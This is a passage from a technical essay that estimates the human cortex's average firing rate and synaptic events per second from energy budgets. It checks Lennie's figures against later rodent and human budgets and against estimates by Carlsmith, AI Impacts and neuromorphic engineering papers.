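Lennie also tested what happens if several inputs are wrong in the same direction. He assumed only a quarter of arriving spikes cause release, a quarter of axons have myelin, and axons and dendrites are 25 percent thicker. He also raised glucose use to 0.50 and the pump's share to 60 percent. Together, these changes give an average firing rate of 0.94 Hz.

Redoing the test roughly shows where the increase comes from:

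1. The cortex makes 0.50 × 475 × 30 = 7,125 micromoles of ATP per minute, or 4.29 × 10^21 molecules. The pump gets 60 percent, which is 2.57 × 10^21.
2. Thicker fibres that fill the same volume have 20 percent less surface (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8), so resting potentials take 0.8 × 9.8 × 10^20 for neurons plus 3.3 × 10^20 for glia, or 1.11 × 10^21. That leaves 1.46 × 10^21 for spikes.
3. Halving the number of releases lowers the currents in receiving neurons to 6 × 10^8 ATP per spike. The smaller surface and the myelin lower the energy of carrying the spike to about 7 × 10^8. The total is 1.3 × 10^9.
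4. 1.46 × 10^21 ÷ 60 ÷ 1.3 × 10^9 ÷ 1.9 × 10^10 = 0.99 Hz.

This is close to Lennie's result. The ATP available for spikes grows almost fourfold, while the ATP per spike falls by about 40 percent, so most of the increase comes from the larger budget.

Carlsmith treats 0.94 Hz as an overestimate and uses a range of 0.1 to 1 Hz. It's unlikely that all five inputs are wrong in the same direction, but 0.94 Hz isn't a strict maximum, since the same calculation gives about 1.3 Hz with the supplement's highest glucose figure, 0.60.

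AI Impacts offers a simpler check, which avoids having to know the fixed costs. Even if nearly all the energy went to signalling, the firing rate would be only about eight times higher. Spikes account for about 13 percent of the cortex's energy use in Lennie's budget, and 100 ÷ 13 is 7.7. The same limit follows from dividing all of the cortex's ATP by the full energy per spike:

3.4 × 10^21 ÷ 60 ÷ 2.4 × 10^9 ÷ 1.9 × 10^10 = 1.2 Hz

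The full 2.4 × 10^9 is correct here because the budget is no longer limited to the pump. 1.2 Hz is a true energy ceiling for the cortex, while 0.16 Hz is an estimate of the actual rate. The ceiling would be too low if spikes used less energy than Lennie estimated.

His other tests keep the fixed costs but let the cortex use more fuel. Each extra spike per neuron per second takes 1.9 × 10^10 × 2.4 × 10^9 × 60 = 2.7 × 10^21 ATP per minute, about 80 percent of what the cortex now uses for everything. The cortex accounts for 44 percent of the brain's glucose use, so higher firing rates quickly become impossible:

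- At 1.8 Hz, the cortex alone would use as much energy as the whole brain normally does.
- With the cheaper spikes of the 0.94 Hz test, it would reach that point at 3.1 Hz.
- At 13 Hz, it would use as much as the whole body.

### Scaling from rats to humans

Nearly all the energy figures come from rodents, and AI Impacts says it is "not particularly confident" in scaling them up. In Lennie's calculation, a human spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's, and maintaining resting potentials uses 2.6 times as much.

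Measurements of dendrites directly support one part of the scaling. The dendrites at the base of a human pyramidal cell, the most common type of neuron in the cortex, have a combined length of 5 to 6 millimetres. They make up about 55 percent of the cell's total dendrite length, which is therefore about 10 millimetres, as the scaling predicts. Lennie had no similar measurement for axons, which use more energy.

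In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) compared six rodent and primate species, including humans. She found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 percent and concluded that neurons in larger brains don't use more energy. This fits Lennie's result if human neurons fire less often to offset the higher energy use of each spike. But it would also fit if human spikes used about as much energy as a rat's, in which case Lennie overestimated the energy per spike and the true firing rate is higher. Total energy use alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

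AI Impacts also notes that other authors attribute much more of the cortex's energy to spikes. It cites 80 percent for all signalling in mammalian cortex, and about 47 percent for spikes from the rodent budget that Lennie scaled up. The 47 percent is too low for this comparison because it covers only the spikes themselves. *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* attributes another 34 percent to the effects of transmitter on receiving neurons, which are also consequences of spikes.

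The rodent budget assumes that neurons fire at 4 Hz and calculates how much energy this would take, whereas Lennie started from measured energy use and calculated the firing rate. The rodent budget's 81 percent follows largely from the assumed 4 Hz, so it isn't independent evidence that human neurons fire more often than Lennie estimated. The 81 percent is also higher than Lennie's 13 percent because it leaves out upkeep unrelated to signalling, which accounts for about half of energy use in Lennie's budget.

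*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives a much higher rate, 9.6 Hz, because it budgets 3.7 watts for spikes, about seven times Lennie's figure, and only 23 picojoules per spike, about an eighth of his.

### How many neurons can be active at once

An average of 0.16 Hz is about one spike per neuron every six seconds, but individual neurons fire at very different rates. In monkeys performing tasks, neurons can briefly fire up to 100 times per second. If some neurons fire that fast, most of the others have to stay nearly silent.

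Lennie defines a strong signal as 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 Hz. If all other neurons are silent, the energy supply can support strong signals in 1 in 312 neurons (0.16 ÷ 50), or about 60 million across the cortex. Any background firing lowers this number.

The limit applies to the cortex as a whole, and an active region can use more than its share. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50 percent when a person goes from darkness to watching a flickering pattern. In Lennie's budget, the extra 50 percent would support another 0.64 Hz (1.7 × 10^21 ÷ 2.7 × 10^21), for a total of 0.80 Hz, enough for 1 in 63 neurons to fire at 50 Hz. If neurons there already fired at 3 Hz in the dark, each spike would have to use less ATP to fit the measured energy use, and he estimates that the additional energy could then support 1 in 25. He considers 1 in 63 more likely, because recordings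 tend to miss quiet cells.

If 3 percent of neurons across the cortex fired at 50 Hz, the average rate would be 1.5 Hz, about nine times what the energy supply can sustain, so only about a tenth of the cortex could work at that level at any moment. Lennie suggests that the brain therefore has to direct energy to the regions that need it, which would explain why it controls blood flow so locally. He sees selective attention as another way to keep total activity within the limit.

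## From firing rate to synaptic events per second

To turn an average firing rate into synaptic events per second, multiply it by the number of synapses. Lennie gives human cortex 7 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre and a volume of 475,000 cubic millimetres, which makes 3.3 × 10^14 synapses. Multiplying each of his firing rates by this count gives:

| Average firing rate (Hz) | Arrivals per second in the cortex | Assumption behind the rate | Type |
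|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0.16 | 5 × 10^13 | Best figure for every input | Estimate |
| 0.94 | 3 × 10^14 | Five inputs that all favour a high rate | High estimate |
| 1.2 | 4 × 10^14 | The cortex has no fixed costs | Ceiling |
| 1.8 | 6 × 10^14 | The cortex uses the whole brain's energy | Ceiling |
| 3.1 | 10^15 | The same, with cheaper spikes | Ceiling |

The rates of 0.16 and 0.94 Hz are estimates of the cortex's actual firing rate. The other three are upper limits that hold if Lennie's figure for the energy per spike is right. The limits of 1.8 and 3.1 Hz account for the cortex's fixed energy use but leave no energy for the rest of the brain, so no living brain could run at those rates.

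The two estimates differ by a factor of six and the ceilings by a factor of only 2.5, because fixed energy use affects the estimates much more than the ceilings.

All five rows count arrivals. If half of them fail to cause a release, the best estimate becomes 2.7 × 10^13 releases per second. A higher failure rate raises the number of arrivals but lowers the number of releases. With 80 percent failures, Lennie's firing rate rises to 0.24 Hz, which gives 8 × 10^13 arrivals and 1.6 × 10^13 releases per second. With 20 percent failures, it falls to 0.12 Hz, which gives 4 × 10^13 arrivals and 3.2 × 10^13 releases per second.

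### The energy one arrival uses

The 1.4 × 10^5 ATP that each arrival uses, or 11 femtojoules, has three parts:

- Currents in the receiving neuron use about 70,000 ATP (half of 140,000, because half of arrivals cause a release).
- Carrying the spike uses about 53,000 ATP (9.2 × 10^8 ÷ 17,500).
- Releasing and recycling transmitter uses about 12,000 ATP (half of 23,000).

Dividing power by 11 femtojoules should reproduce the table, and it does:

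- The cortex's 4.5 watts of ATP ÷ 1.1 × 10^-14 joules = 4.1 × 10^14 arrivals per second, which matches the row for 1.2 Hz.
- The 0.52 watts left for spikes ÷ 1.1 × 10^-14 joules = 4.7 × 10^13, slightly below the 5.3 × 10^13 that 0.16 Hz gives.

The small gap in the second result arises because the 0.52 watts doesn't cover releasing and recycling transmitter. Using only the pump's share of the energy, about 10 femtojoules, closes the gap. The agreement checks only the arithmetic, because both routes use the same energy per spike and an error in that figure would affect both.

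Dividing the whole brain's 10 watts of ATP by 1.1 × 10^-14 joules per arrival gives a simple energy ceiling of 9 × 10^14 arrivals per second. This assumes that the brain has no fixed energy use and that every arrival uses as much energy as one in the cortex.

A cautious upper limit should assume a low energy per arrival. In Lennie's test with low-energy spikes, which gave 0.94 Hz, each spike uses roughly 1.3 × 10^9 ATP for pumping and another 1 × 10^8 for transmitter. That is 80,000 ATP per arrival, or 6.4 femtojoules, so 10 watts would support 1.6 × 10^15 arrivals per second. Even with every uncertain input chosen to raise the limit and no energy set aside for upkeep, his figures give a limit not far above 10^15.

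### From the cortex to the whole brain

Lennie calculates that the cortex uses 34 milligrams of glucose per minute, out of 77 for the whole brain, which is where his share of 44 percent comes from. The simplest way to include the other 56 percent is to assume that it supports arrivals as efficiently as the cortex does, and to divide the cortical rate by the cortex's share:

- The best estimate becomes 5.3 × 10^13 ÷ 0.44 = 1.2 × 10^14 arrivals per second.
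- The high estimate becomes 3.1 × 10^14 ÷ 0.56 = 5.6 × 10^14. The divisor changes because this estimate assumes that the cortex uses more glucose, about 43 milligrams per minute.
- The ceiling at 1.2 Hz becomes 4.1 × 10^14 ÷ 0.44 = 9 × 10^14, the same as dividing 10 watts by 11 femtojoules.

The rows for 1.8 and 3.1 Hz cannot be scaled up because they already account for the whole brain's energy use. Scaling them would imply more than twice that amount.

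Counting synapses gives a similar answer. AI Impacts guesses that the whole brain has 1.3 to 2.3 times as many synapses as the cortex, based on the cortex's share of brain volume and energy use. If synapses outside the cortex receive spikes at the average cortical rate, the best estimate for the whole brain is 7 × 10^13 to 1.2 × 10^14 spike arrivals per second. This is only weak confirmation, because the guess is partly based on energy use.

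The assumption of equal efficiency is weakest for the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain. According to the endnotes to Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy study, the cortex has only about 19 percent of the brain's neurons, and almost all the others are in the cerebellum. About 50 billion of these are granule cells, which are tiny and have four or five short dendrites each. The cerebellum also has up to 15 million Purkinje cells, which are much larger. An older study in rats counted about 175,000 synapses from granule cell axons on each Purkinje cell.

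If human Purkinje cells have as many, they receive 1.5 × 10^7 × 175,000 = 2.6 × 10^12 of these synapses, less than 1 percent of the number in the cortex. Assuming 100 synapses per granule cell would give 5 × 10^12, or 1.5 percent of the number in the cortex. Adding the two figures would count the synapses from granule cells to Purkinje cells twice. Carlsmith warns of this and doesn't attempt a total for the cerebellum.

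By these numbers, most of the brain's neurons together hold only a small share of its synapses, so cortical averages can't be applied to every neuron. If all 86 billion neurons had 17,500 synapses each, the brain would have 1.5 × 10^15 synapses, about twice the top of AI Impacts' range. Firing rates also differ between neurons. Purkinje cells are active most or all of the time, according to a review quoted in Open Philanthropy's endnotes, while many cells in the cortex are nearly silent.

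The energy per arrival in the cerebellum could be higher or lower than in the cortex. A granule cell has little membrane, so each spike uses little energy, but that energy is divided among few synapses. Suppose its axon is 5 millimetres long, uses 8 × 10^6 ATP per millimetre, as in Lennie's cortex, and reaches 100 synapses. Carrying the spike would then use 400,000 ATP per arrival, three times the total energy per arrival in the cortex. A thinner or shorter axon could bring this below the cortical figure.

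The 56 percent also includes white matter, which has few synapses and spends very little of its energy on spikes, so 1.2 × 10^14, the scaled-up version of Lennie's best estimate, is more likely to be too high than too low. If the rest of the brain contributed no arrivals, the total would be 5 × 10^13, so extending the estimate beyond the cortex changes it by little more than a factor of two. The extension matters more for the ceiling, because 9 × 10^14 is too low if arrivals outside the cortex use much less than 11 femtojoules each.

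### More synapses make each spike use more energy

The same energy supply limits both the number of synapses and the firing rate. A neuron with more synapses sets off more releases with every spike, so each spike uses more ATP and the brain can sustain fewer of them. A common upper estimate of the event rate multiplies the highest plausible number of synapses by the highest plausible firing rate, as if the two were independent.

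Carlsmith's range, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses at 0.1 to 1 Hz, has this problem at the top end. He raises it in endnote 136, which appears in full in Open Philanthropy's version of the study. He suggests using metabolic evidence to determine which combinations of synapse count and firing rate fit the brain's energy budget. For example, he writes that 10,000 synapses per neuron may be incompatible with higher average firing rates. He adds "I have not investigated this" and credits Carl Shulman with the idea.

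Lennie's figures are enough for a rough investigation. Suppose a cortical neuron keeps its 100 millimetres of axon but has n synapses on it. Carrying a spike uses 9.2 × 10^8 ATP whatever n is, and currents in the receiving neurons use 70,000 ATP per synapse. The cortex has 6.5 × 10^18 ATP per second for this work, so:

arrivals per second = 6.5 × 10^18 × n ÷ (9.2 × 10^8 + 70,000 × n)

With 1.9 × 10^10 neurons, the results are:

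| Synapses in the cortex | Synapses per neuron | ATP for pumping per spike | Sustainable rate (Hz) | Arrivals per second | Arrivals if the rate stayed at 0.16 Hz |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 × 10^14 | 7,900 | 1.5 × 10^9 | 0.23 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 2.4 × 10^13 |
| 3.3 × 10^14 | 17,500 | 2.1 × 10^9 | 0.16 | 5.3 × 10^13 | 5.3 × 10^13 |
| 6.7 × 10^14 | 35,000 | 3.4 × 10^9 | 0.10 | 6.8 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^14 |

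Doubling the number of synapses raises arrivals by only 27 percent. However many synapses there are, arrivals can't exceed 6.5 × 10^18 ÷ 70,000 = 9.3 × 10^13 per second, because at that rate the synapses would use all the available ATP and leave none for sending spikes.

Even this probably overstates how much large synapse counts raise the rate of synaptic events. If the axon has to grow in proportion to fit additional synapses, carrying a spike also takes more energy. The energy per arrival then stays the same, so the extra synapses add no arrivals. The additional membrane would also leak more sodium at rest, leaving less ATP for spikes.

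In Carlsmith's example of 10,000 synapses per neuron, a complete spike uses about 1.7 × 10^9 ATP. If all cortical neurons fired at 1 Hz, spikes would use 58 percent of the cortex's ATP. That doesn't fit Lennie's budget, in which 87 percent goes to processes that don't depend on firing, but it would fit a budget in which that share was below 42 percent. Carlsmith's highest combination, 10^15 synapses at 1 Hz across the brain, would need 11 watts at 11 femtojoules per spike arrival, which is more than the brain's 10 watts of ATP. With the lower-energy spikes it would need 6.4 watts, which is possible only if everything else in the brain runs on the remaining 3.6 watts.

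The table's count of 1.5 × 10^14 synapses matches a figure in Open Philanthropy's endnotes, which cite Pakkenberg and colleagues (2003) for about that many in human neocortex, or roughly 7,000 per neuron. The endnotes also give cortical counts of 1.64 × 10^14 and 2 × 10^14, so Lennie's 3.3 × 10^14 is on the high side. He assumed that human neurons have more synapses than rat neurons, but Argonne National Laboratory reports that primates have fewer synapses per neuron than mice.

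If the lower synapse counts are right, the estimate falls by only about a third, to 3.5 × 10^13. The sustainable firing rate of 0.16 Hz assumes 17,500 synapses, and with fewer synapses the energy budget allows a higher rate, 0.23 Hz. Multiplying the lower counts by 0.16 Hz would ignore this increase and cut the estimate by more than half.

Neuron density can cause the same kind of mistake. Lennie's supplement lists densities for human cortex from 11,000 to 60,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, while estimates of synapse density range only from 6 to 8 × 10^8. Multiplying the highest neuron density by 17,500 synapses per neuron gives 1.05 × 10^9 synapses per cubic millimetre, more than any of those estimates. At 60,000 neurons, the usual 7 × 10^8 synapses works out to about 12,000 per neuron. Starting from synapses per cubic millimetre, as the first table does, is safer because the count then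 doesn't depend on neuron density.

### Energies that already assume an event rate

Lennie's estimate of 2.4 × 10^9 ATP per spike is based on ion counts and membrane measurements. It doesn't depend on the brain's total power, so dividing that power by it gives an independent estimate of the spike rate. Some published energies per event were calculated by assuming an event rate and dividing the brain's power by it. Dividing the power by one of these energies just returns the assumed rate.

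Neuromorphic engineering, which builds circuits modelled on neurons, has a traceable example. Hasler and Marr (2013), in *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, wanted to know how far such circuits are from the efficiency of the brain. They measured computation in multiply-accumulates, or MACs, each of which is one multiplication followed by one addition. Their figure for the brain comes from three steps:

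1. The brain has 10^12 neurons and uses 20 watts, so each neuron uses 20 picowatts (2 × 10^-11 watts).
2. Each neuron does at least as much computation as a circuit that picks out words in speech, using 1,000 synapses. Duplicating all the neurons would take 10^20 MACs per second.
3. 10^20 ÷ 20 watts = 5 × 10^18 MACs per joule, or 2 × 10^-19 joules per MAC.

The figure of 2 × 10^-19 joules per MAC comes from dividing the brain's measured power, 20 watts, by 10^20 MACs per second, which is a judgement about how much arithmetic would imitate a neuron. Dividing 20 watts by that figure therefore gives 10^20 MACs per second again, and a reader may mistake the result for evidence from the brain's energy use.

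Other estimates in the same paper also make the assumed rate uncertain. Hasler and Marr estimate that the word-spotting computation takes about 10 million MACs per second for each neuron, not counting learning and other functions. For 10^12 neurons, that makes 10^19 MACs per second, a tenth of the figure in step 2. They also give formulas for other neuron models. With 1,000 synapses per neuron and 1,000 updates per second, a simple artificial neural network would need 10^18 MACs per second for the whole brain, and a detailed simulation of dendrites would need 5 × 10^20. Dividing 20 watts by these two rates gives 2 × 10^-17 and 4 × 10^-20 joules per MAC, so the brain's apparent efficiency varies 500-fold depending on the neuron model.

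About half of the brain's 20 watts reaches the cells as ATP, so the detailed simulation would leave 2 × 10^-20 joules for each MAC. Pumping a single sodium ion out of a cell takes more than that, 2.7 × 10^-20 joules, so these figures have little to do with real events.

Hasler and Marr nonetheless use 5 × 10^18 MACs per joule as the benchmark for biology, and conclude that the brain is eight to nine orders of magnitude more efficient than digital hardware can become. This comparison is a reasonable way to estimate how much power a machine would save if it did the assumed computation on the brain's energy budget, but it can't be used to determine how much computation the brain does.

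An estimate by Carver Mead shows how an error in an assumed rate would carry over into a calculated ceiling. Carlsmith quotes Mead (1990) as giving the brain 10^16 synapses, each receiving about ten pulses per second, and a total of 10^16 operations per second. Carlsmith notes that something seems to be wrong, since the product is 10^17. Dividing 20 watts by the stated total gives 2 × 10^-15 joules per operation, and dividing by the product gives 2 × 10^-16. Calculating a ceiling from either energy would return the rate used to derive it, so the two ceilings would also differ tenfold.

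Hasler and Marr also calculate an energy per spike, and this estimate is only partly circular. They assign 5 of the 20 watts to sending spikes and assume that 10^12 neurons fire at 0.5 Hz, which gives 10^-11 joules per spike, about a twentieth of Lennie's 1.9 × 10^-10. With 10^11 neurons, the number they say recent data support, the result would be 10^-10 joules, so most of the gap comes from their assumed neuron count. They later describe their results as consistent with the low firing rates found in cortex, but a low firing rate was one of their inputs.

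This calculation is more useful because it also predicts axon length, which anatomists can measure. Hasler and Marr infer from the energy per spike that an axon has a capacitance of 245 picofarads, which they convert to an average length of 30.6 millimetres at a diameter of 1 micrometre. That axon would have a surface of about 96,000 square micrometres, close to the 94,000 of Lennie's longer, thinner axon. But at the usual 10^-14 farads per square micrometre, that much membrane would have a capacitance of 960 picofarads. Charging it would take about four times the energy available per spike at their assumed firing rate.

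## How later energy budgets change the answer

Lennie's figure of 11 femtojoules per arrival comes largely from a rodent energy budget that he scaled up to human neurons. Researchers have since corrected the rodent budget and produced others for human cortex. Some of the changes lower the energy per event, which raises both the ceiling and the estimate of the actual rate. Others increase the spike-dependent power, which raises only the estimate, because the ceiling is already calculated as if all the power went to events.

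### Why mammalian spikes use less energy

In the rodent budget, Attwell and Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, neurons fire at 4 Hz. Spikes take 47 percent of the signalling energy, the effects of glutamate on receiving neurons 34 percent, resting potentials 13 percent and glutamate recycling 3 percent. The total behind these percentages is 3.29 × 10^9 ATP per neuron per second, according to BioNumbers' *Distribution of signaling-related ATP usage among different cellular mechanisms*. It adds up as follows:

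1. A spike uses 3.84 × 10^8 ATP and the glutamate signalling it causes uses 3.28 × 10^8, for a total of 7.12 × 10^8.
2. At 4 Hz, that is 2.85 × 10^9 ATP per second.
3. Resting potentials add 0.44 × 10^9.

At 9.2 × 10^7 neurons per cubic centimetre, this comes to 30 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute (BioNumbers, *Specific energy usage in neocortex*). Measured energy use in rat grey matter is 33 to 50, so signalling at 4 Hz seemed to explain most of it.

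The weak point was the assumption that a spike admits four times the minimum sodium. That figure came from the squid giant axon, where the sodium and potassium currents overlap far more than they do in mammals. Howarth and colleagues cite measurements showing that cortical pyramidal neurons admit only 1.24 times the minimum. The factor is 2 for Purkinje cells and, in a computer model, 1.04 for cerebellar granule cells.

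*Synapses* links this efficiency to myelin, but the rat hippocampal axons with a factor of 1.3 are unmyelinated, so myelin can't be the whole explanation. The saving should therefore also apply to Lennie's cortical axons, which he treated as unmyelinated.

Replacing the factor of 4 with 1.24 lowers the estimated energy use of a rodent spike from 3.84 × 10^8 to 1.19 × 10^8 ATP. Burroni, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, quote this lower figure from the revised budget, along with a total of 2.22 × 10^9 ATP per neuron per second. With glutamate signalling included, the estimate is 4.47 × 10^8 ATP per spike, 37 percent less than in the earlier budget.

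In Howarth and colleagues' new budget for the cortex, receiving neurons use 50 percent of the energy, spikes 21 percent, resting potentials 20 percent, transmitter release 5 percent and recycling 4 percent. Receiving neurons use as much energy as before, and their share rose from 34 to 50 percent only because the total shrank.

*Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* gives a different reason why early budgets ranked spikes above synapses: they assumed too low a probability of transmitter release. But the ranking changes in the revision even though that probability stays the same. The criticism also fits Lennie's budget poorly, because receiving neurons already use more energy than spikes in it.

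The same correction to Lennie's human figures works out like this:

1. Carrying a spike takes 9.2 × 10^8 × 1.24 ÷ 4 = 2.85 × 10^8 ATP.
2. Currents in receiving neurons still take 1.2 × 10^9, so pumping takes 1.5 × 10^9 ATP per spike instead of 2.2 × 10^9.
3. The sustainable firing rate rises from 0.16 to 0.23 Hz, and arrivals in the cortex from 5.3 × 10^13 to 7.5 × 10^13 per second.
4. The complete energy per arrival falls to about 98,000 ATP, or 7.8 femtojoules, so the whole-brain ceiling rises from 9 × 10^14 to 1.3 × 10^15.

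*Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* suggests that energy budgets underestimate the energy used to recycle transmitter. If so, doubling Lennie's figure of 12,000 ATP per arrival for release and recycling would lower his original ceiling by only about 8 percent.

The lower estimate of energy per spike also left the rodent budget short of measured energy use. Howarth and colleagues add 25 percent of the total for housekeeping, meaning upkeep unrelated to signalling, and still reach only 27.2 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, against the measured 33 to 50. They think uncertainty about housekeeping is the most likely reason. More frequent spikes would also close the gap. Each additional spike per neuron per second would use about 4.1 micromoles (4.47 × 10^8 × 9.2 × 10^7 × 60 ÷ 6.02 × 10^23), so it would take another 1.4 to 5.6 Hz. The missing energy could therefore be going to fixed upkeep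 or to many more synaptic events, and adding up ion counts can't show which.

### Cheap spikes and high fixed costs in the cerebellum

The correction matters even more for granule cells, which make up most of the brain's neurons. Howarth and colleagues estimate that each one uses 1.32 × 10^8 ATP per second for signalling when it fires at 3 Hz, and that 10 percent of this goes to spikes, or 4.4 × 10^6 ATP per spike. Divided among 100 synapses, that is 44,000 ATP to carry the spike to each one, slightly less than Lennie's 53,000 for the cortex. Applying Lennie's cortical energy per millimetre to a granule cell's axon would give about 400,000.

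Most of a granule cell's energy goes to maintaining the resting potential of its thin axon, which is about 4.5 millimetres long in rats. Across the cerebellum, maintaining resting potentials uses 54 percent of signalling energy. Once housekeeping is included, only about 28 percent of the cerebellum's energy use depends on spikes, compared with 60 percent in the cortex. Doubling the granule cells' firing rate from 3 to 6 Hz would raise signalling energy by just 17 percent.

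A whole-brain ceiling based on cortical energies could be too low, because granule cell spikes use little energy. It is also risky to scale the cortical estimate of actual arrivals to the rest of the brain in proportion to energy use, because a large amount of that use is fixed.

### How much of the human cortex's energy goes to signalling

Opinion on how much of the brain's energy goes to signalling has changed greatly. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* recounts that during the first decade of brain imaging, many researchers believed the share was only a few percent. One reason was a low estimate of the energy per spike. Another was that active regions seemed to get their extra energy mainly by breaking down glucose without oxygen, which yields little ATP.

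More recent estimates of the share of energy used for signalling are far higher. In *Cortical energy demands of signaling and nonsignaling components in brain are conserved*, Hyder, Rothman and Bennett (2013) compared signalling and nonsignalling energy use across species and levels of brain activity. Nonsignalling use was about a quarter of signalling use in both rats and humans, so signalling takes about 80 percent of the total. Another budget, built from electrical and anatomical measurements of human and rat cells and checked against brain scans, gives about 70 percent for awake, resting cortex. In white matter the proportions are nearly reversed. *The restless brain* gives a range of 60 to 80 percent for the brain's signalling, with a caution about the basis for this estimate.

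Lennie's share for spikes and their effects is 13 percent. Part of the disagreement is about words, since Attwell and Laughlin count resting potentials as signalling and Lennie subtracts them as a fixed cost. The firing rate matters too. In Howarth and colleagues' rodent budget, each neuron uses about 4.4 × 10^8 ATP per second for resting potentials and 7.4 × 10^8 for housekeeping, however often it fires. With 4.47 × 10^8 ATP per spike, the spike-dependent share would be:

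- 60 percent at 4 Hz
- 27 percent at 1 Hz
- 6 percent at 0.16 Hz

Comparing energy use at different levels of activity tests Lennie's share better than any budget with an assumed firing rate, because a completely silent cortex would use only the energy that doesn't depend on spikes. In Lennie's budget, silencing every neuron would save 13 percent of the cortex's energy. But according to *Synapses*, brain scans show a large decrease in energy use under anaesthesia, which doesn't stop all firing. This suggests that Lennie's budget assigns too much energy to processes that don't depend on spikes, though it isn't decisive, because anaesthetics may also reduce energy use in other ways.

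Engl and colleagues lean towards his view, saying that only about half of the brain's energy use is directly related to information processing. But that figure covers the whole brain, including white matter, where most of the energy goes to upkeep.

Hyder and colleagues' 80 percent would raise Lennie's estimate. The cortex makes 3.4 × 10^21 ATP per minute, and a complete spike uses 2.35 × 10^9 ATP (his 2.4 × 10^9 before rounding). If the whole 80 percent depends on spikes, neurons can average 1.0 Hz, which gives 3.4 × 10^14 spike arrivals at synapses per second. If it also has to cover the 1.3 × 10^21 ATP per minute that Lennie assigns to resting potentials, the rate is 0.53 Hz, which gives 1.8 × 10^14 arrivals per second. At 70 percent, the rates would be 0.89 and 0.40 Hz. All four rates are well above 0.16 Hz.

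Measurements of ATP production in human visual cortex agree fairly well with Lennie's total. *Synapses* gives 11.1 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute at rest, compared with the 12 implied by his glucose figure (0.40 × 30). Using 11.1 would lower the ceiling by 8 percent. It would lower his firing rate by about a third, to roughly 0.1 Hz, because the pump's half of the ATP would shrink while maintaining resting potentials would still use 1.3 × 10^21 molecules per minute.

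The same measurements make a larger difference to Lennie's argument about active regions. He relied on a 50 percent rise in glucose use when a person watches a flickering pattern, but in these measurements visual stimulation raised ATP production only to between 12.5 and 13.0 micromoles per gram per minute. By his figures, each additional spike per neuron per second uses about 9.4 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, so the increase would support only another 0.15 to 0.20 Hz, instead of 0.64 Hz. Differences between the stimuli may explain part of the gap, and so may glucose that active tissue takes up but doesn't burn completely, which adds little ATP.

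### Communication and computation

Levy and Calvert instead divide the cortex's energy between communication and computation. Communication includes spikes and transmitter release, which carry a neuron's output to other neurons. Computation is what a neuron does with its inputs before it fires. They assign 3.5 watts of ATP to communication and 0.1 watts to computation, a ratio of 35.

An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and the ratio at just over 20. The figure for computation halved within a year, so the ratio of 35 is less certain than it looks.

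The ceiling should be calculated from the 0.1 watts plus the power for communication, 3.6 watts in total, because the 11 femtojoules per arrival includes the energy of carrying spikes and releasing transmitter, which Levy and Calvert count as communication. Dividing the 0.1 watts alone by 11 femtojoules would give only 9 × 10^12 arrivals per second. The 3.6 watts happens to be 80 percent of Lennie's 4.5 watts for the cortex. If all of the 3.6 watts depends on spikes, it supports the same 1.0 Hz, or 1.4 Hz with the mammalian spike, which uses less energy. If communication also includes keeping axons ready to fire, the rate would be lower.

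The figures in *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) can mislead in a similar way. The paper gives the energy of a synaptic event as 1.6 × 10^5 ATP, or 26 femtojoules, but at 8 × 10^-20 joules per ATP, it should be 13 femtojoules. The larger number is right if it refers to the glucose needed to make the ATP, since 2,910,000 joules per mole of glucose divided by 30 ATP is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules per ATP molecule. To get events per second, a reader would then have to divide the brain's 20 watts of glucose, rather than its 10 watts of ATP, by 26 femtojoules. The event also appears to be a release, because 1.6 × 10^5 ATP is almost exactly Lennie's figure for one release and its effects (140,000 + 23,000).

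Levy and Calvert's most useful number for this calculation may be the number of synaptic transmissions needed to make a neuron fire. They obtain values of 2,500 and 2,000. Every release from one neuron is received by another, so if we average over the cortex and ignore connections with the rest of the brain, the number of releases a neuron receives per spike it fires must equal the number each of its spikes causes. Lennie assumes that each spike causes 8,750 releases, about four times as many as Levy and Calvert's values imply.

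The rodent budget supports the lower number. Dividing its 3.28 × 10^8 ATP for glutamate signalling by 163,000 ATP per release gives about 2,000 releases per spike. A human neuron with 10,000 synapses, a quarter of which release transmitter when a spike arrives, would cause 2,500 releases per spike. If each spike used the lower mammalian amount of energy and fixed energy use matched Lennie's estimate, such neurons could fire at an average of 0.54 Hz. Spikes would then arrive at cortical synapses 1.0 × 10^14 times per second, twice Lennie's figure.

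### Whether human neurons use more energy than rodent ones

Lennie's spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in a human as in a rat. Herculano-Houzel cast doubt on this kind of scaling by dividing each species' glucose use by its number of neurons:

| Species | Neurons in the brain | Glucose per neuron (10^-9 micromoles per minute) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mouse | 7.1 × 10^7 | 5.20 |
| Rat | 2.0 × 10^8 | 6.10 |
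| Squirrel | 4.7 × 10^8 | 7.05 |
| Macaque monkey | 6.4 × 10^9 | 4.93 |
| Baboon | 1.1 × 10^10 | 6.00 |
| Human | 8.6 × 10^10 | 5.44 |

The number of neurons varies 1,213-fold, but glucose use per neuron shows no trend with brain size. These averages mix cortical neurons with cerebellar ones, which are far more numerous and each use just over a twentieth as much glucose. In the cortex alone, glucose use per neuron varies more, at 1.50 × 10^-8 micromoles per minute, plus or minus about a third. Lennie's figures of 190 micromoles per minute and 1.9 × 10^10 neurons give 1.0 × 10^-8 micromoles per minute per neuron, at the bottom of that range.

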